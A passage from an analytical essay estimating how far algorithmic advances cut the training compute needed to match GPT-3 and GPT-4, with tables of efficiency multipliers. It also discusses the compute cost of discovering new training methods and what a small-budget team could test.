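|---|---|---|
| Modernised Transformer and training recipe | 1.25 to 6 | Probably most of it |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1.25 to 5 | Yes, if the leak is right |
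| OpenAI's unpublished methods | 1.5 to 13 | Those found by 2022 |
| Chinchilla split of model size and data | 1.5 to 4.5 | Apparently |
| Better training text | 1 to 6 | In part |

1. For the modernised Transformer, the author started from a measured gain of 6× and marked it down, because the experiment had stopped at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.
2. Papers on mixture-of-experts reported 4× to 7×. The author marked this down too, since one study had found that the benefit shrinks with scale.
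3. The range for unpublished methods is mostly inference. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly took four to five times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing better on language tasks, which suggested that OpenAI was at least twice as efficient.
4. The Chinchilla saving is the firmest. By the scaling law, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens would slightly beat GPT-3 with about a third of its compute.
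5. For better text, the author relied on small models trained on strictly filtered web pages, and again made a deduction for scale.

The author estimated each saving as if the earlier ones were already in place, which allows for some overlap. A simulation then repeatedly drew a random value from the range for each saving and multiplied the values together. The median total saving was 170×, so reaching GPT-3's level would have taken about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Better use of the chips raised the hardware saving to about 413×, but didn't further reduce the number of operations.

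Very little of the 170-fold saving from GPT-3 applies to GPT-4. Dividing by about 3 for the Chinchilla split and 2.5 for mixture-of-experts leaves 23. The author's median estimates of the gain from unpublished methods were all between 2.2 and 3.5, so if GPT-4 also had most of those methods, 7 to 10 remains. Some of that comes from the modernised Transformer, which OpenAI was probably using by then, so the saving from GPT-4 could be in single digits.

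### A budget for GPT-4's level

The same approach gives a budget for matching GPT-4 on a broad index of exam scores, starting from a minimal codebase. That codebase trains a dense model with AdamW on 2019-style web text, using the Chinchilla split of compute between model size and data. Each cell below gives a low, a middle and a high multiplier for the further gain once the rows above it are in place. The range from low to high is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true value.

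| Source of saving | Relative to GPT-4's compute | Relative to the bare script's | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known architecture and optimiser gains | 1.5 / 3 / 6 | 4 / 10 / 20 | Mostly measured for the script; partly guessed for GPT-4, whose recipe is secret |
| Data filtering | 1.5 / 3 / 6 | 2 / 4 / 12 | Measured for the script, but only at 10^19 FLOP; guessed for GPT-4 |
| Distillation, including long reasoning | 5 / 15 / 50 | 5 / 15 / 50 | About 10 estimated from real models; the rest guessed |
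| Long reasoning without a teacher (replaces the row above) | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 3 / 10 | Guessed |
| Undiscovered methods | 1 / 2 / 10 | 1 / 2 / 10 | Guessed |

The middle value for architecture relative to GPT-4 is the product of about 2 for sparser mixture-of-experts, 1.1 for the optimiser and 1.3 for everything else. The factor of 4 for filtering relative to the script is Patel and Han's combined 15× divided by the 3.7 for the recipe.

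Developers can still filter data within the budget without a teacher model, because people can do the labelling that a language model usually does. According to the GPT-3 estimate, 100,000 labels would cost €25,000 at one label a minute and €15 an hour. That is almost as much as the training run.

Long reasoning helps less when there is no teacher model to learn from. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces, and Forethought cites several works in which small models stopped improving far earlier than large ones.

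| Comparison | Known methods only, middle | All rows, middle | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's compute, with a teacher | 135 | 270 | 50 to 2,500 |
| GPT-4's compute, without a teacher | 27 | 54 | 10 to 500 |
| The bare script's compute, with a teacher | 600 | 1,200 | 200 to 13,000 |
| The bare script's compute, without a teacher | 120 | 240 | 40 to 2,600 |

The ranges are calculated as if the errors in different rows were independent, so they are narrower than the span from the product of all the low values to the product of all the high values. If the errors are correlated, for instance because every gain shrinks with scale, the true ranges are wider. None of these totals include training the teacher model.

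Real models provide a rough check on these estimates. With a teacher, known methods give a 135-fold reduction, somewhat more than the 70- to 80-fold reduction that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next probably show on a combined index. It is reasonable for the estimate to be somewhat higher, because developers trained such models for longer than necessary. Without a teacher or long reasoning, the first two rows give a 9-fold reduction, compared with the 6-fold reduction that DeepSeek-V3's base model showed on MMLU.

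The middle values imply that the bare script would need about 4.4 times GPT-4's compute, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $130,000. ZAYA1-8B used slightly more compute than that and scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. Most of the thousandfold reduction has therefore already happened, provided that it is measured from the script, a teacher model is allowed and GPQA Diamond is the only test.

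The possible reduction is far smaller when measured by loss on ordinary text, because the gains from filtering and long reasoning no longer count. Relative to GPT-4, that leaves a factor of 3 from architecture and a factor of 2 from undiscovered methods, which multiply to 6. Apple's experiments suggest that training with a teacher model might double that.

The high totals depend most on the least certain row. Without undiscovered methods, training with a teacher would reach a thousandfold reduction relative to GPT-4 only if known methods did more than seven times better than their middle estimate.

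### What it costs to find new methods

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab distinguish compute-independent advances, which help in both small and large runs, from compute-dependent ones, which need large amounts of compute to help much and can make small runs worse. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. One was FlashAttention, which Nesov would not count. Josephson credits compute-dependent advances, above all the Transformer, with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

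If that is right, experiments are a bottleneck. A team without large clusters can't tell which ideas will help large models, so it will miss the most valuable ones. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for attention. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, which already had enough memory, and its value became clear only as models grew.

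The Transformer is a poor example of the bottleneck, though. Gundlach and colleagues found it about eight times more efficient than an LSTM at roughly 10^15 FLOP, an amount of compute that costs almost nothing. By Josephson's own definition, that makes the Transformer compute-independent, even though its gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran their final experiments, including the ones that revealed the difference in slope, in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

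*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute researchers reported using to develop each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would now cost less than $60.

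These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, which may have taken much more compute. The requirements have also grown about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. If this continues, Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028, nearly 50 times the budget for the thousandfold target. But the growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, since those with plenty have little reason to economise.

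In a related reply to Josephson, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can now afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale but is out of reach for most outsiders.

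More capable AI researchers might find better methods with the same compute. *A path to human autonomy* predicts that they will combine ideas that already exist in separate published papers, and suggests that a millionfold improvement is possible once AI does most of the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such researchers could design a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. The algorithm would probably work outside the tasks used to develop it, because learning algorithms transfer well even when trained models don't. For example, the same algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both chess and Go.

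The article also suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and that this slowdown could very plausibly prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. The agents tested on the speedrun up to August 2026 mostly tuned and combined known methods, which supports Ho's view so far. Improving data may be easier, since an automated researcher can test a new filter simply by training models on the filtered data, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted.

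### What a team with only the target budget could test

A budget of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $30,000, pays for one full-sized training run, leaving nothing for experiments. The same budget could instead pay for about 490 nanochat runs of the size that matches GPT-2, or 2,800 runs of the original 45-minute speedrun baseline.

A sensible team would spend about a tenth of its budget training an old and a new recipe at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. The results would show whether the new recipe's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. The team would then extrapolate by a factor of about 20 to its final run, much less than most published extrapolations. It could also compare a few filters or optimisers this way, and rule out changes whose benefit disappears by 10^21 FLOP.

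The team could not test many combinations. Ten changes that can each be on or off give 1,024 versions. Trying them all at the size of the speedrun baseline would use more than a third of the budget, and at nanochat's size it would take twice the budget. A method that only starts to help above 10^21 FLOP would look useless in every test small enough to fit the budget. The team also couldn't repeat the final run if it failed, or find out how much of the result was luck.

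Reasoning is especially hard to develop this way. Ho points out that reinforcement learning for reasoning would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, so the team would learn little from its small test models about whether it will work on the final one. If the rules allow outside models, the team can practise on a downloaded base model instead, or start from the data mixtures and code that AMD released with Instella-MoE. If they don't, the team can't properly test its reasoning recipe until it has spent most of the money.
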